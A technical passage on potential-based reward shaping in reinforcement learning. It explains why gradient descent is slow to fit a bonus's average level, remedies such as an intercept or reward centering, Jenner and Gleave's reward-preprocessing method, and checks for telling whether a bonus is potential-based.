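### Why gradient descent can miss the average bonus

The weights of linear features can be fitted without iteration. If each row of a matrix B lists the features of one state and θ lists their weights, then φ = Bθ, and the least-squares routine can solve for θ with MB in place of M. For a neural network, the usual method is gradient descent, which repeatedly changes all the parameters a little in the direction that reduces the error fastest.

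Its speed depends on the condition number, the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of the normal matrix MᵀWM. In the two-state example, the eigenvalues are the factors 3.62 on the difference between the potentials and 0.02 on their sum, which gives a condition number of 181 at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.99 it is about 19,800. A step size that suits the difference is far too small for the sum. Starting from Φ = 0, with a step size that fits the difference in a single step, gradient descent gives these residual shares for the hand-written bonus:

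| Steps | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Exact solution | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The excess comes from the average of the four bonuses, which is 0.25. The regression can fit this average only by lowering both potentials a long way. At γ = 0.99, the error curve looks flat after 1,000 steps, but a designer who stopped then would report almost twice the true share.

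Wang and Ueda (2021), in *Convergent and Efficient Deep Q Network Algorithm*, explain why the level moves so slowly. When gradient descent corrects the error on a transition from s to s', it changes the value of s' by −γ times the change in the value of s, so the two changes almost cancel and the average value hardly moves. They show that the condition number approaches (1 + γ)²/(1 − γ)² for a long loop of states and grows like N² for an undiscounted run of N steps to a terminal state. Gradient descent on the squared error takes time proportional to N², compared with N for ordinary Q-learning. In a grid world, doubling the width and the time horizon together made Q-learning take about four times as long and gradient descent on the squared error about eight times as long.

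The problem is not peculiar to loops. Sharifnassab and Sutton (2023), in *Toward Efficient Gradient-Based Value Estimation*, prove that for any fixed policy, with one value per state, the condition number of the squared Bellman error is at least

[(1 − γh)²/4] × min(1/(1 − γ)², l²),

where h is the average probability of staying in the same state and l is the average episode length. At γ = 0.99, with episodes of at least 100 steps and h at most 0.1, this exceeds 2,000. For one chain of 100 states it exceeds 96 million. Terminal states help because they fix the level of the potential, but the l² in the formula means that they help much less when episodes are long. Using fewer features usually improves the condition number too. In a test on a 200-state chain, however, it also made the values at the minimum less accurate.

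A designer can avoid most of the wait by starting from a better potential. *STARC* constructs standard forms of a reward from a policy's value function, and these forms are easy to compute whenever the value function is easy to approximate. Similarly, the designer can learn a value function for −F by temporal-difference updates and use it as the starting potential for minimising J. In the two-state example, the temporal-difference solution already has a residual share of 0.2525. However, temporal-difference updates can diverge with a neural network. *Bellman Residual Minimization for Control* (2026) reports that Baird originally proposed gradient descent on the squared error because it converges, though sometimes slowly.

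Another remedy is Sharifnassab and Sutton's RAN algorithm, which approximates the Gauss–Newton method and is much less sensitive to the condition number. RAN needs double sampling to learn values in a random environment, but not to fit a potential.

### A separate parameter for the level

In a task that never ends, the designer can remove the slow direction altogether. A constant potential k adds (γ − 1)k to every fitted bonus. The regression can therefore fit

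F ≈ b + γΦ(s') − Φ(s),

where b is a single free number called an intercept. The network then has to represent only the differences between states, and the full potential is Φ(s) + b/(γ − 1). If the parameters in the two-state example are b and d, with Φ(A) = d/2 and Φ(B) = −d/2, the condition number drops to about 2 at both discount factors, and gradient descent finds b = 0.25 within a few steps.

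Reinforcement learning researchers use the same technique for value functions. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) subtracts the average reward from every reward before learning. Its example is a loop of three states in which one step earns 3 and the other two earn nothing. The state values are 6.15, 3.93 and 4.92 at γ = 0.8, and 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99 at γ = 0.99. Centring reduces the latter to 1.01, −1.01 and −0.01. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) adds that when a network has to learn a large constant separately for each state, its errors can mask the differences between states, which are the useful part.

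The intercept b is invalid in a task that ends, because it would also apply to the last step. The potential of the next state must be zero on that step, so a constant k in the potential contributes −k instead of (γ − 1)k. In the earlier task with a detour through M, b = 1 and Φ = 0 would fit the harmful bonus of 1 per step perfectly. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* points out that an earlier paper on shifting all rewards by a constant missed this condition.

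For tasks that end, a correct version adds b on ordinary steps and b/(1 − γ) on steps into a terminal state, which is equivalent to giving all non-terminal states the same potential. At γ = 0.99, the final steps then count a hundred times as much as the others in setting b. Sharifnassab and Sutton found that gradients of the squared error contain large outliers, usually on the last transition of an episode. On other steps, the parameters affect Φ(s) and γΦ(s') in similar ways and the effects nearly cancel, but the last step has no second effect to cancel the first. Many training programs clip large gradients by default, which discards some of the information that determines the level of Φ.

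### Simplifying whole rewards with a learned potential

The closest published relative of this regression is still a 2022 paper by Jenner and Gleave, *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*. They wanted to make learned rewards readable, so they started from a complete reward instead of a bonus and used gradient descent to find a potential that makes

R(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

as simple as possible. They tried two notions of simplicity. A sparse reward is close to zero on most transitions, and a smooth one changes little from one step to the next. For each, they minimised either absolute values or the logarithm of one plus the absolute value.

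The first tests used a 10 × 10 grid with a separate potential for each cell. One reward was 1 at a goal in the corner and 0 elsewhere, and another favoured a diagonal path to the goal. Jenner and Gleave disguised both with potential-based terms built from the distance to the goal, its negative, or random numbers. In every case the method recovered a reward close to the original, even for the path reward, which is not sparse.

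Jenner and Gleave then applied the method to rewards that neural-network and tabular methods had learned from artificial data, either expert demonstrations or comparisons between pairs of behaviours. In the grid, the reward learned from comparisons still looked very noisy afterwards, although the goal was somewhat easier to see. The reward learned from demonstrations differed even more from the true one. Since each cell had its own potential, an overly simple potential function cannot explain the remaining noise. They conclude that the learned rewards were not just shaped versions of the true reward.

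The same conclusion is harder to reach in mountain car, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Its states are continuous, so the potential was a small neural network or, in some runs, a linear function. Jenner and Gleave learned one reward from comparisons that used the true reward, and another from comparisons that used the true reward plus a potential-based term. They built this term from the optimal value function to imitate people who reward progress. The method made both learned rewards much simpler, especially the second, but noise remained.

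To find out whether the noise was real, Jenner and Gleave ran the method on the true reward with known potential-based terms added. For two linear terms, it recovered the true reward exactly, up to a constant shift. For a more complex term, it simplified the reward but did not recover it exactly. None of the results contained noise like that in the learned rewards, so they judged that the noise probably reflected real errors in what the models had learned.

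The control supports that interpretation but does not prove it. The method did not completely remove the complex term, so it can leave something behind even when a suitable potential exists. A learned reward might also contain a potential-based term that changes more abruptly than those tested, and a small network would leave that term in the residual, where it would look like noise.

Later papers appear to cite the method rather than use it. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists it as a way to evaluate a reward model. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) explains the original reward instead, on the grounds that interpretable versions can perform worse. Jenner and Gleave note that an equivalent reward can be harder to learn from, but this doesn't matter to a designer who only wants to inspect the residual.

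### Testing a bonus with a network

Their control suggests how to interpret a residual from a network. The designer can proceed as follows:

1. Build a bonus from a known potential and fit it with the same network, data, optimiser and number of steps. Its residual is pure approximation error, and it gives a floor for the method. The known potential should match the real bonus in size, in average and in roughness, meaning how sharply the values change between neighbouring states. It should not come from the same kind of network, which could represent it exactly and make the floor too low. Walking distance around walls is a good candidate for a navigation task.

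2. Add a known conflict to the control bonus, such as a fixed amount for clockwise steps, and fit it again. The residual should rise by roughly the non-potential part of what was added. If it stays at the floor, the network is memorising or the log contains too few checks, and a small residual for the real bonus means nothing.

3. Fit the real bonus with larger and larger networks until the residual stops falling on both training and held-out runs. If only the training residual keeps falling, the network has begun to memorise. A plateau can also mean that gradient descent has stalled, so the control needs a new fit at each size. A residual share of 0.08 is unremarkable if the control's is 0.07, but suggests a real conflict if the control's is 0.001.

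4. Run the bonus code directly on the transitions with the largest residuals. The real potential may simply be harder to fit than the control, so a gap between the two residuals is only evidence. A diamond with a nonzero curl is proof, and it involves no fitted function.

Diamonds are hard to find in a continuous task, but if the agent can wait, there is a simpler check. Under a potential-based bonus with γ below 1, waiting in s forever must earn the same total as moving to s' and waiting there forever:

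F(s, wait, s)/(1 − γ) = F(s, a, s') + γF(s', wait, s')/(1 − γ).

The designer can test this on any transition with three calls to the bonus code. A one-time bonus of 1 for picking up a key fails the test because the left side is 0 and the right side is 1, even though its residual share can be as low as 0.01. The clockwise bonus on the track fails in the same way if riders can stop. The test gives false alarms if waiting is impossible in either state.

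Without discounting, the corresponding check is that the bonuses around every loop sum to zero. *ViStep-RL* (2026), a paper on training visual agents for long tasks, considers rewards that depend on a progress score between 0 and 1 before and after each step. It proves that if such a reward sums to zero around every loop, it equals h(new score) − h(old score) for some function h. The proof needs only loops of up to three steps that pass through the score 0, and it defines h of each score as the reward for going from 0 to that score. A reward equal to the current score fails the check because an agent that stays at 0.5 earns 0.5 on every step.
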